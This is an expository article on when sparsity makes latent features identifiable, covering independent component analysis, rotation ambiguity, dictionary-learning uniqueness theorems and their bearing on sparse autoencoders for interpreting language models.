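# Sparsity as a condition for identifying latent features in representation learning

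## What has to be recovered, and why independence alone is not enough

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that turns raw data, such as images, sound recordings or text, into lists of numbers that are easier to work with. Each number is a feature. Researchers often want these features to match the variables that produced the data, as well as to help with later tasks. Such variables might be the position and colour of an object in a photograph, or the separate voices in a recording of a crowded room. Identifiability theory is the study of when researchers can expect such a match. A representation is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible set of underlying variables, apart from harmless differences such as their order.

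Sparsity is one assumption that can provide such a guarantee. Broadly, it means that most of the relevant numbers are zero, either because only a few underlying variables are active at once or because each variable affects only a few measurements. The idea is old in signal processing and neuroscience, but it has become more prominent because researchers now use sparse methods to split a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. They sometimes describe those parts as the model's true features. To judge that claim, we need to know what "true" could mean here and why the more familiar assumption of statistical independence does not settle the question.

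### The model and its ambiguities

Identifiability results begin with an account of how the data arose. A vector of latent factors z = (z₁, …, zₙ), which nobody observes, passes through an unknown mixing function f and produces the observed data:

x = f(z).

Much of this theory developed in independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method in which the latent factors are called sources. The standard assumption is that the sources are independent, so their joint density is a product p₁(z₁)p₂(z₂)…pₙ(zₙ). *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the set-up with the cocktail party problem. The sources are the voices of people talking at the same time, the observations are the signals at several microphones, and the mixing function depends on the room's acoustics and the positions of the microphones. The task is to recover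 both the voices and the mixing function from the recordings alone.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the classical definition: a model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of observations. Their example of a model that fails this condition is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so μ = 1, σ = 1 and μ = 2, σ = 2 give the same probability of heads. Because the problem is in the model, neither more tosses nor a better estimation method can tell these settings apart.

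For neural networks the definition needs some adjustment, because many parameter settings compute the same function. One imagines unlimited data and perfect training, collects every parameter setting that reaches the lowest possible expected loss, and asks whether all of them give the same features up to some stated ambiguity. A single good solution is no evidence on this point, since the question concerns its rivals. And the value of a positive answer depends on how large the stated ambiguity is. The main classes, from the weakest result to the strongest, are these:

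| Remaining ambiguity | Learned features y, given true factors z | What the result still supports |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | y = h(z) | No information is missing, but every feature may depend on every factor |
| Linear map | y = Mz, with M invertible | A linear readout can recover each factor; single features have no meaning of their own |
| Rotation | y = Rz, with R orthogonal | Distances and angles are right as well; single features still have no meaning |
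| Component-wise change with permutation | each yᵢ is an invertible function of one factor | Each feature tracks exactly one factor, on a possibly distorted scale |
| Scaling with permutation | each yᵢ is a constant times one factor | The factors themselves, apart from order, sign and unit |

Naming an individual feature requires recovering the factors up to one of the trivial ambiguities in the last two rows. No data could determine the factors' order or units. Doubling a factor and halving its effect in the mixing function, for example, leaves the observations unchanged. The table orders the classes by how much one learns about single factors, but they do not all nest, since a distorted scale is not a linear map. For nonlinear mixing, Gresele and colleagues take the fourth row as the target. Independence cannot fix the scale, because if two factors are independent, so are any functions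 of each taken separately.

### Gaussian factors and the rotation problem

The gap between the third row and the last is easiest to see with two latent factors z₁ and z₂ that are independent standard Gaussians, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends on a point only through its distance from the origin. Now turn the factors by 45 degrees:

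y₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,  y₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so y₁ and y₂ are again two independent standard Gaussians. If x = Az for some matrix A, then x = (AR⁻¹)y as well, where R is the rotation. The two descriptions fit any data set equally well but give different factor values for individual data points. For example, a point with z = (1, 1), where both factors are equally active, has y = (0, 1.41), where one factor is absent and the other is strong.

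The angle and the number of dimensions don't matter. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states the general result that every orthogonal transformation of a standard Gaussian vector has the same distribution as the original. Counting equations and unknowns leads to the same conclusion. The covariances of n observed variables give n(n + 1)/2 distinct numbers, while the mixing matrix has n² entries. In two dimensions, that makes three equations for four unknowns, which leaves the angle free. A Gaussian distribution contains no information beyond its means and covariances, so it can't provide the missing equation.

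Linear ICA avoids this problem by assuming that the factors are not Gaussian. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001) illustrate this in *Independent Component Analysis* with two factors spread evenly between −√3 and √3, which gives each variance 1. Their joint density fills a square. Linear mixing turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges are parallel to the columns of A. Whitening, a linear step that removes correlations and gives every direction the same variance, then turns the parallelogram back into a square, usually a tilted one. The only remaining unknown is the angle of tilt, which is visible in a square but not in a round Gaussian cloud.

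At a tilt of 45 degrees, for instance, y₂ reaches its largest value, √6, only at a corner of the square, where y₁ must be 0, so the two variables are not independent. Kurtosis, a common measure of distance from the Gaussian, also distinguishes the original factors from their mixtures. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, it equals the average of the fourth power minus 3, which is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for the uniform distribution. A combination q₁z₁ + q₂z₂ with q₁² + q₂² = 1 has kurtosis −1.2(q₁⁴ + q₂⁴), or −0.6 at 45 degrees. Mixing moves the result towards the Gaussian, consistent with the central limit theorem, so the least Gaussian directions are the original factors.

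If the mixing is linear and invertible, the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, the data determine the factors up to scaling and permutation. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace this theorem to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s and, in its modern form, to Comon in 1994. Their 2023 review also gives a short proof under mild smoothness conditions. After whitening, any alternative set of factors has the form y = Uz with U orthogonal. If these factors are also independent, the logarithm of their density is a sum of functions of one variable each, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal everywhere. In terms of the true factors, that matrix equals UDUᵀ, where the diagonal matrix D holds the curvatures of the functions log pᵢ(zᵢ). A Gaussian has constant curvature −1, so if all factors are Gaussian, the matrix is −I for every U and doesn't constrain U. Non-Gaussian factors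 have varying curvature, so when at most one factor is Gaussian, there is a point where all entries of D differ. A matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one set of unit eigenvectors, apart from order and sign, so U can only reorder the factors and flip their signs.

When several factors are Gaussian and the rest are not, ICA still recovers the non-Gaussian ones, and only the Gaussian ones stay mixed with each other, as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out in the 2001 textbook.

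### Why nonlinear mixing breaks the guarantee

Linear mixing is hard to defend as a description of how objects and lighting combine into a photograph, but the guarantee no longer holds if the mixing function can be any smooth invertible map. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that infinitely many solutions always exist in that case. There are two standard ways to construct these solutions, and each rules out a different way of restoring the guarantee.

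The first construction dates to Darmois in the early 1950s and uses only percentile ranks. Take two observed variables with any joint density. Let y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), the rank of x₁ in the whole population. Like all percentile ranks, it is uniform between 0 and 1. Let y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁), the rank of x₂ among cases with the same value of x₁. Within every such group, y₂ is also uniform between 0 and 1, so knowing x₁ gives no information about y₂, and y₁ and y₂ are therefore independent. The step is reversible because y₁ determines x₁, and x₁ and y₂ together determine x₂. The same method extends to more variables by ranking each one among cases that have the same values for all the earlier ones.

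The Darmois construction produces independent features from which the data can be reconstructed exactly. But the first feature depends only on the first measurement, so if that measurement mixes several factors, the feature does too. Suppose two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the measurements are x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂. Given the total x₁, z₂ is uniformly distributed between 0 and x₁. The Darmois features are therefore the rank of the total and the share z₂/(z₁ + z₂), each of which depends on both factors. Linear ICA would get this example right, because the mixing is linear and the factors are not Gaussian. It relies on the restriction to linear maps to exclude the Darmois features, which are as independent as the true factors.

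The construction can also produce many different wrong answers. Taking the measurements in a different order gives another solution, and applying different linear maps to the data first gives a continuum of them. Gresele and colleagues add that the construction yields independent features even when the original factors were dependent. Finding independent features in a data set is therefore not evidence that independent factors produced it.

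One might still hope that knowing the distribution of the factors in advance would help. The second construction removes that hope. It transforms the factors into a different set with exactly the same distribution:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile rank, uᵢ = Fᵢ(zᵢ), where Fᵢ is the cumulative distribution of that factor.
2. Convert each rank into the standard Gaussian value with the same rank, gᵢ = Φ⁻¹(uᵢ), where Φ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution.
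3. Rotate the vector g by any angle. The Gaussian cloud does not change.
4. Reverse the second step and then the first, to return to the original scales.

With factors uniform between 0 and 1 and a rotation of 45 degrees, the point (0.84, 0.84) becomes roughly (1, 1) on the Gaussian scale, then (0, 1.41) after the rotation, and finally (0.50, 0.92) back on the uniform scale. Over the whole population, the new factors are still independent and uniform. A mixing function that first undoes these steps and then applies f generates the same data from the new factors. The rotation problem therefore returns, and non-Gaussian factors no longer prevent it. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) observe in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* that stretching each axis separately is enough to turn any such factor into a Gaussian.

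In practice, a model can reconstruct every data point, match the data distribution exactly and have independent features, even though each feature is a thorough mixture of the real factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that popular deep generative models, including variational autoencoders, often make the problem worse by assuming Gaussian latent variables, which brings back even the rotation ambiguity of the linear case.

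### Side information or sparsity

One remedy is to observe an additional variable, such as a time index or a class label. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) belongs to a line of work that assumes the factors are independent given this variable's value, while their distributions change with it. Large enough changes rule out the rival solutions, but Zheng and colleagues point out that most of these results require the variable to take many distinct values.

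Sparsity is the alternative that needs no label. The 45-degree rotation turns the point z = (1, 0), which has one active factor, into y = (0.71, 0.71), which has two. Likewise, if each factor affects just one measurement, the mixing matrix has two non-zero entries before the rotation and four after it. The rotation changes the number of zeros but leaves the Gaussian density the same. Zheng and colleagues use this difference to show that a suitable sparsity condition on the mixing matrix can identify even linear Gaussian factors, a problem researchers had long regarded as hopeless.

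One can assume sparsity in three places. The first is the code, where most factors are zero for any given data point, just as a sentence touches on only a few of the many topics a language can express. Dictionary learning makes this assumption, and its uniqueness theorems concern linear mixing. The second is the influence of the factors on the observations. Every factor may be active all the time, but each affects only some of the measured variables, and the pattern of which factors affect which variables (structural sparsity, in one version) identifies the factors. The third is change, where only a few factors or a few of the links between them are involved from one moment to the next, under an intervention, or between one prediction task and another.

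These assumptions are separate, and one can hold where another fails. For example, the overall brightness of a video scene is never zero and affects every pixel, so it violates the first two. But it may well stay constant for long stretches and then change without the other features changing when someone turns on a lamp, which is the kind of event the third assumption concerns. Saying only that "the representation is sparse" therefore leaves open which theorem, if any, could apply. The process that generated the data also has to be sparse, because a sparsity penalty pushes any model towards zeros whether or not that process had them.

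### Repeatable and correct

So far "recovered" has meant that the learned features equal the true factors up to some ambiguity. Much of the evidence researchers can collect instead shows that training a model twice produces similar features. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) defines these two properties separately. Let S be the set of all parameter settings that minimise the expected loss, and let H be a group of permitted transformations, such as rotations or reorderings with sign changes.

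- Run-to-run identifiability, which they call statistical identifiability, holds up to H if for any two solutions in S, with representations r and r′, some h in H gives r = h(r′).
- Ground-truth identifiability, their structural identifiability, holds up to H if for every solution in S some h in H gives h(r) = u, where u is the true latent variable behind the data.

Both definitions also have an approximate form, in which the two sides may differ by up to a tolerance ε. Only the second definition refers to a true u, and it assumes that this u exists and that the data point determines it.

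Ground-truth identifiability implies run-to-run identifiability. Suppose two representations r and r′ both match the truth u, so that h(r) = u and h′(r′) = u for some h and h′ in H. Then r = h⁻¹(h′(r′)). Since H is a group, applying h′ and then h⁻¹ is also a permitted transformation, so r and r′ match each other. If each representation matches the truth only to within δ, the errors add up and the two match each other to within 2Cδ, where C bounds how much the permitted transformations can stretch distances.

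The converse fails, as Nelson and colleagues show with a misspecified regression. Suppose the true relation is y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every analyst fits a straight line by least squares. With enough data, they will all obtain the line y = x − 1/6. This answer is unique and repeatable but wrong, because the true curve was not among the candidates. Similarly, if a representation's model class or penalty excludes the real factors, all optimal solutions may distort them in the same way.

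The two properties were easy to confuse in linear ICA. If the data do not come from a linear mixture of independent factors, an exact linear decomposition into independent parts generally does not exist, so results about its uniqueness have little to apply to. The difference matters more for modern networks. A theorem of Roeder, Metz and Kingma, restated by Nelson and colleagues, shows that ideally trained next-token predictors have the same last-layer representation up to a linear map, under fairly mild conditions. That places them in the second row of the table above, but the theorem does not establish whether anything in the world corresponds to their coordinates. Nelson and colleagues also compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and found that the representation spaces matched better as a whole than axis by axis. The average mismatch was 13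 per cent of the diameter of the space when any linear map was allowed, 15 per cent with rotations and reflections, and 22 per cent when the coordinates could only be reordered.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the main method behind current claims about true features. It is motivated by the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In a plane, three directions 120 degrees apart can carry three features as long as only one is active at a time, but if all three are equally active they cancel out. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, and it would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. An SAE takes an activation vector a from the network under study, computes a code c = ReLU(Wa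 + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and reconstructs the activation as â = Dc + d. Training adjusts W, b, D and d to make the reconstruction error ‖a − â‖² small while keeping the code sparse, either by penalising the size of its entries or by keeping only the k largest. The columns of D are called atoms, and together they form the dictionary. In the notation used above, the activation vector corresponds to x, the dictionary is a linear mixing function and the code is an estimate of z. The dictionary is normally overcomplete, with many more atoms than the activations have dimensions, so it has no inverse, the ICA theorem for square matrices does not apply, and any guarantee that the code recovers z has to come from the code's sparsity.

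When someone reports that an SAE has found a model's features, three questions need separate answers. The first is mathematical: whether the best possible dictionary is unique, given unlimited activations and the stated assumptions. The second is whether training finds that dictionary. Gradient descent on a finite sample may stop at one that is far from the best, even if a theorem proves that the best one is unique. The third is whether the network uses the features in the dictionary. An SAE of this kind learns from the activations alone, and a direction can be present in them without affecting what the later layers compute.

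## When a sparse linear dictionary is unique

For linear mixing, there are fairly precise theorems on when the best possible dictionary is unique. They usually write the model as

y = Aa,

where y is a data vector with n entries, A is an unknown dictionary of m atoms, and a is a k-sparse code, so at most k of its m entries are non-zero. For a sparse autoencoder, y is one activation vector of the network under study, and the letter a now stands for the code.

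If the dictionary is known, uniqueness only requires each data point to have a single k-sparse code. If it is unknown, the data must also rule out every other dictionary, except those that differ only in the order, sign and scale of their atoms.

### Three atoms in a plane

If a dictionary has three atoms in a plane, no two of them on the same line through the origin, and k = 1, then every data point is a multiple of one atom and the data lie on three lines. If each line contains at least one non-zero data point, any three-atom dictionary that reproduces the data with 1-sparse codes must have one atom along each line. The dictionary is therefore unique up to the order, sign and scale of its atoms.

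The guarantee fails when k = 2. Any two independent vectors span the plane, so every dictionary with two non-parallel atoms reproduces every point exactly, and more data can't rule any of them out. The codes are ambiguous even when the dictionary is known. For example, three atoms of equal length placed 120 degrees apart sum to zero, so the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same point.

Many sparse autoencoders use a ReLU, which rules out negative entries in the codes. This removes the ambiguity in the codes here, because the three atoms divide the plane into three sectors, and each point is a non-negative combination of only the two atoms that border its sector. But the dictionary is still not unique, because rotating all three atoms by the same angle gives another dictionary that covers the plane equally well.

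### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Two codes a and a′ give the same output exactly when A(a − a′) = 0. If both are k-sparse, their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, so two different codes can give the same output only if some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent. Conversely, splitting any such dependence into two parts with at most k atoms each gives two different k-sparse codes with the same output. The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. The spark condition, that no two different k-sparse codes give the same output, is therefore equivalent to spark(A) > 2k. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) starts from this condition to explain ambiguity in sparse autoencoders.

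In the plane, three atoms have spark 3, so the condition holds for k = 1 and fails for k = 2. An overcomplete dictionary can satisfy it only if the data have at least 2k dimensions. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every matrix with at least 2k rows satisfies it. The condition also makes a proposed code easy to verify, a question that Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad raise in their review of sparse representation. If a code reproduces y and has at most k non-zero entries, it is the sparsest code, however it was found.

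No fast general method is known for checking that a particular dictionary satisfies the spark condition. The condition also allows atoms that are almost linearly dependent, so a tiny error in y can change the code completely. Two stronger conditions address these problems.

Mutual coherence, μ, is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms, and it is easy to compute. Scale the atoms to length 1 and suppose that p of them are dependent, so that some combination of them with non-zero coefficients equals zero. Take the inner product of that combination with the atom that has the largest coefficient, c. This atom contributes c, and each of the other p − 1 atoms contributes at most μ|c|, so they can cancel it only if (p − 1)μ ≥ 1. Any set of fewer than 1 + 1/μ atoms is therefore independent, and the spark condition holds whenever

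k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Coherence can't be very small in an overcomplete dictionary. *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing*, a survey, gives the Welch bound, written here as μ ≥ √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))). For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.0325, so a coherence test can't guarantee unique codes beyond k = 15. Almost every dictionary of that size satisfies the spark condition up to k = 384, so failing the coherence test is weak evidence that the codes aren't unique.

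The restricted isometry property also gives protection against small errors. It holds for s-sparse codes with constant δ < 1 if

(1 − δ)‖a‖² ≤ ‖Aa‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖a‖² for every s-sparse a.

With s = 2k, the lower bound applies to the difference between any two k-sparse codes. Different codes therefore have different outputs, and two codes whose outputs differ by η differ by at most η/√(1 − δ). Checking the property requires examining every combination of s atoms, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces it with an approximate version for the codes that actually occur.

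### When the data determine the dictionary as well

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the spark condition also makes the dictionary itself unique, given enough suitable data. Suppose A satisfies the condition, and every one of the possible supports of size k occurs in sufficiently many samples in general position, meaning that any k codes with the same support are linearly independent. Let B be any other dictionary with m atoms that reproduces all the data with k-sparse codes b. Then

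A = BPD and b = PDa,

where P is a permutation matrix and D is an invertible diagonal matrix. In other words, B contains the same atoms in a different order and on different scales, and the codes match accordingly.

The case k = 1 shows why. Suppose the data consist of m samples, one equal to each of the atoms A₁, …, A_m.

1. The rival dictionary reproduces each sample with a 1-sparse code, so Aᵢ = cᵢB_π(i) for some number cᵢ and some atom π(i) of B.
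2. No cᵢ is zero. Otherwise Aᵢ would be zero, and the codes "one unit of atom i" and "nothing" would give the same output, which the spark condition forbids.
3. No two atoms of A use the same atom of B. If π(i) = π(j), then Aᵢ = (cᵢ/cⱼ)Aⱼ, so a code that uses only atom i and a code that uses only atom j would give the same output. The spark condition forbids this as well, unless i = j.
4. The map π therefore sends m atoms to m different atoms. Since B has only m, π is a permutation, and A = BPD.
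5. For any sample, Aa = Bb = A(D⁻¹Pᵀb). Both a and D⁻¹Pᵀb are 1-sparse, so by the spark condition they are equal, which gives b = PDa.

For larger k, a data point no longer lies along an atom, so the proof first recovers whole subspaces. There are C(m, k) possible supports, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from m. Suppose k·C(m, k) samples share a support S. The rival dictionary also has only C(m, k) supports, so by the pigeonhole principle at least k of these samples share a rival support S′. Those k samples are linearly independent, so they span the k-dimensional space of the atoms in S. They also lie in the space spanned by the rival atoms in S′, which has at most k dimensions, so the two spaces are equal.

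Repeating this for every support matches each subspace spanned by k atoms of A with one spanned by k atoms of B. Hillar and Sommer then intersect these subspaces. Under the spark condition, the subspaces of two supports meet only in the span of the atoms they share. If k = 2, for example, the plane spanned by atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane spanned by atoms 1 and 3 in the line through atom 1. If k is larger, intersecting the subspaces of supports that share k − 1 atoms matches (k − 1)-dimensional subspaces of A and B, and repeating this step eventually leaves lines, each containing one atom of A and one of B.

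Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) had already proved a theorem of this kind in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, but they made assumptions about the rival solution. The rival dictionary had to satisfy the spark condition, and its codes had to have exactly k non-zero entries, cover every support and avoid certain coincidences. Nobody can check these properties for every possible solution. Cohen and Gillis (2018) comment in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* that the condition excluding coincidences comes close to assuming uniqueness. Hillar and Sommer restrict only the size of the rival dictionary and the sparsity of its codes. The size must be limited because a dictionary with one atom for each data point reproduces all the data with 1-sparse codes.

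A unique dictionary need not look meaningful. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that used a random matrix to compress image patches of 16 by 16 pixels to half their dimension. The atoms learned from the compressed data looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches revealed the localised, oriented stripes that sparse coding usually finds in natural images. So the appearance of the atoms is a poor test of whether learning has recovered the underlying codes.

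### How much data the theorem needs

With 16 atoms and k = 3 there are C(16, 3) = 560 supports. Hillar and Sommer give two main sample counts:

- For a given dictionary that satisfies the spark condition, k + 1 random codes on each support are enough with probability one. That makes 4 × 560 = 2,240 samples.
- A single set of codes that works for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition needs k·C(m, k) samples on each support, following the pigeonhole argument. That makes 3 × 560² = 940,800 samples.

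The figure of 2,240 assumes that the samples are deliberately chosen so that exactly four fall on each support. If the supports occur at random with equal probability, about 9,000 samples are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing each one at least four times. Real data make this harder still, because some combinations of features are rare and others never occur.

Sparse autoencoders are too large to meet this requirement in practice. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, which is small by current standards, there are about 10⁹⁶ supports, and ten billion activation vectors cover at most 10¹⁰ of them. The theorems of Hillar and Sommer and of Aharon and colleagues therefore can't be used to prove that a dictionary of this size is unique. But the sample counts in these theorems are sufficient, not necessary, so falling short of them doesn't show that the dictionary is ambiguous.

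### Fewer supports, and noise

Garfinkle and Hillar show that the data can cover only some of the supports, provided that every atom belongs to the same number of them and is the only atom common to all those that contain it. For example, with 16 atoms in a circle, the 16 runs of three neighbours are enough. Atom 3 belongs to {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}, which have only atom 3 in common. With k = 4, the rows and columns of a 4 by 4 grid of atoms give eight supports, which are enough because each atom is the only one shared by its row and column.

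The dictionary doesn't have to satisfy the full spark condition, because only dependences among the combinations of atoms that occur in the data matter. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six atoms, of which the first five are perpendicular and the sixth is the sum of atoms 1, 3 and 5. For k = 2 the spark condition fails, because atom 6 minus atom 1 equals atom 3 plus atom 5. But if the atoms are arranged in order around a circle and the data only combine neighbours, atoms 6 and 1 occur together while atoms 3 and 5 never do. The data therefore never contain both sides of this equation, and the dictionary is still recoverable.

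Each support still needs many samples, since a rival dictionary could spread them over all its own supports. The guarantee requires more than (k − 1)·C(m, k) samples per support, or at least 1,121 for 16 atoms and k = 3. The 16 runs therefore require 17,936 samples, compared with 940,800 when every support has to occur. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, the number of supports falls to 4,096, but each still needs about 10⁹⁸ samples. If the rival codes use only q different supports, the same argument needs just (k − 1)q + 1 samples on each true support, but such a limit would still have to be proved for every rival. In simulations with small sets of supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that the pigeonhole step almost always succeeds with a small fraction of the samples the guarantee requires.

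Their main result is that if noise moves each data point by at most η from Aa, then every dictionary that reproduces the data to within η with k-sparse codes has atoms within a constant times η of the true ones, after reordering and rescaling. The codes are also close to the true codes. The constant is larger when the subspaces spanned by the atoms in different supports meet at small angles, or when the codes on a support are nearly dependent. It is generally infeasible to compute for large dictionaries.

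The guarantee holds only below a certain noise level, because a large enough permitted error lets a different dictionary fit the same data. Suppose two perpendicular atoms of length 1 each appear alone in the data. The point halfway between them is 0.71 away from both, so if the permitted error is at least 0.71, a dictionary can replace the two atoms with their average. A theorem about exact reconstruction is therefore not enough for a sparse autoencoder that leaves a sizeable part of each activation unexplained. Garfinkle and Hillar also show that a learned dictionary with somewhat more atoms than the true one still contains some of the true atoms, though the guaranteed number falls as the excess grows.

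### What suffices for a complete dictionary

If the dictionary is complete, with as many independent atoms as the data have dimensions, Cohen and Gillis do not need to count supports. They use the m hyperplanes that are each spanned by all but one of the m atoms. Each atom lies on all of these hyperplanes except one, so the hyperplanes determine the atoms. A k-sparse data point has at least m − k zeros in its code, so it lies on at least m − k of the hyperplanes.

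The simplest case has three atoms in three dimensions with k = 2, so the data lie on three planes. Suppose that one plane contains four data points, no two of them on the same line through the origin. The three planes of any rival dictionary must cover these four points, so one of them contains at least two. Two independent points determine a plane through the origin, so that rival plane is the true one. The other two rival planes must then cover three points on a second true plane, which identifies it in the same way. Two points are enough to identify the last plane. Nine points, divided four, three and two among the planes, therefore make the dictionary unique.

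Nine samples arranged in three groups of three may not determine a unique dictionary. Cohen and Gillis construct such a set with two different dictionaries, which disproves an earlier published theorem. The example depends on an exact alignment that random data would almost never produce, but it shows that how the samples are spread over the atoms can matter more than how many there are.

A hyperplane must appear in every rival solution if it contains more than m(m − 2)/(m − k) data points, any m − 1 of which are independent. To see why, suppose no rival hyperplane coincides with the true one. Each of the m rival hyperplanes then contains at most m − 2 of the points, so there are at most m(m − 2) incidences between points and rival hyperplanes. But every point lies on at least m − k rival hyperplanes, so the true hyperplane can contain at most m(m − 2)/(m − k) points. For 16 atoms and k =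 12, the condition requires 57 points on each hyperplane but as few as 228 samples in total, because one sample can lie on several hyperplanes. Using random codes on every support would take 23,660 samples. When a tenth of the code entries are zero, the minimum total grows linearly with m, at roughly 100 samples per atom.

The formula also gives low totals for very sparse codes, but no data can meet the theorem's condition at that sparsity. With 16 atoms and k = 3, it gives 18 points on each hyperplane and at least 23 in all. Each of the 18 points leaves out at least 12 of the hyperplane's 15 atoms, which makes at least 216 omissions, so some atom is missing from at least 15 of the points. Those 15 points lie in a 14-dimensional space, so they can't be linearly independent, which the theorem requires them to be. The same problem occurs with 4,096 atoms and k = 40, where the formula gives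 a total of about 4,176. The theorem is therefore useful for moderately sparse codes but doesn't explain uniqueness at the sparsity typical of autoencoders. It also doesn't carry over directly to overcomplete dictionaries, which have far more hyperplanes to identify.

### Local and global guarantees under an L1 penalty

So far sparsity has meant a strict limit on the number of non-zero entries. In practice, researchers often minimise the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, while keeping the atoms at length 1. This changes the question from whether a rival sparse dictionary exists to whether the true dictionary gives the lowest L1 norm.

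Most results of this kind are local. The true dictionary is locally identifiable if no small change to it lowers the expected penalty. A completely different dictionary might still have a lower penalty, so local identifiability is weaker than the ground-truth identifiability defined earlier. *Local Identifiability of l₁-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2015) gives a sufficient and almost necessary condition for complete dictionaries, which improves considerably on Gribonval and Schnass's 2010 condition. For a dictionary with coherence μ, local identifiability can hold even when the codes have on the order of 1/μ² non-zero entries on average. The number of samples needs to grow only like m log m, which is far more realistic than the number needed to cover every support.

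Even the local guarantee can fail. Suppose two atoms are perpendicular, and 30 per cent of the samples use only atom 1, 10 per cent use only atom 2 and 60 per cent use both. All strengths are positive and vary independently, with an average of 1, so the average L1 norm is 0.3 + 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.6. If atom 2 is tilted towards atom 1 by a small angle ε, in radians, samples that use both atoms need less of atom 1, and their L1 norm falls by about ε on average. Samples that use only atom 2 now also need a small negative amount of atom 1, so their L1 norm rises by about ε on average. The overall average changes by about 0.1ε − 0.6ε = −0.5ε. The tilted dictionary therefore has a lower average L1 norm, even though the average number of non-zero entries rises from 1.6 to 1.7.

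If the strengths were negative as often as positive, the gains and losses in the samples that use both atoms would cancel, and this tilt would raise the penalty. Many of the probabilistic theorems assume such symmetric strengths, so they don't automatically apply to sparse autoencoders with a ReLU, whose activations are never negative.

### Geometric conditions for a global guarantee

Hu and Huang (2023), in *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, obtain a global result for complete dictionaries by changing the objective. They limit the L1 norm of each atom's activations over the whole data set to 1 and minimise |det A|, the volume of the parallelepiped whose edges are the atoms. They call the activations sufficiently scattered if, after each atom's activations are rescaled to have L1 norm 1, every weighted sum of them has an L1 norm at least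 as large as the Euclidean length of the weight vector w. The two may be equal only if w has a single nonzero entry.

The proof compares the volume of the true dictionary with that of any rival. A rival's codes are m linear mixtures of the true codes, with weights given by the rows of a matrix W, and its volume is the true volume divided by |det W|. The limit on the L1 norm and the scattering condition together ensure that no row of W is longer than 1. Since |det W| is the volume of the parallelepiped whose edges are the rows of W, it is at most the product of their lengths. It is therefore at most 1, and no rival has a smaller volume than the true dictionary. The volumes are equal only if the rows are perpendicular, have length 1 and each involve one atom, so such a rival differs from the true dictionary at most in the order and signs of its atoms.

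An example with two atoms shows the connection with sparsity. If half the samples use only atom 1 and the other half use only atom 2, always with strength ±1, a mixture with weights (cos θ, sin θ) has L1 norm |cos θ| + |sin θ|. This exceeds 1 except when one weight is zero, so the condition holds. If every sample uses both atoms, with all four sign combinations equally common, the L1 norm is the larger of |cos θ| and |sin θ|. At 45 degrees it is 0.71, so the condition fails.

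Hu and Huang prove that random codes satisfy the scattering condition with high probability when each entry is independently non-zero with the same probability and the non-zero values are Gaussian with mean zero. Their bound on the probability of failure drops below 5 per cent at about 320 samples for 16 atoms with three active on average, and at about 3.5 million samples for 4,096 atoms with 40 active on average. Unlike Wu and Yu, they don't need low coherence. But their guarantee applies to the volume objective and does not cover a plain L1 penalty, and checking whether given codes satisfy the condition is computationally hard in general.

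Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *BLISS*, extend the condition to systems that change over time, where sparse unknown inputs drive a state that evolves by an unknown linear rule. Their stronger version, persistent scattering, guarantees recovery of the rule, the dictionary and the inputs together. They tested it on simulated systems with 100 state variables and 25 inputs, and counted a run as successful if all three errors were at most 1 per cent. Success fell sharply from almost certain to almost impossible as the inputs became denser or the recordings shorter. The algorithm tolerated denser inputs when it was given the true rule, which reduces the task to ordinary dictionary learning. Poe and colleagues leave noise and overcomplete dictionaries for future work.

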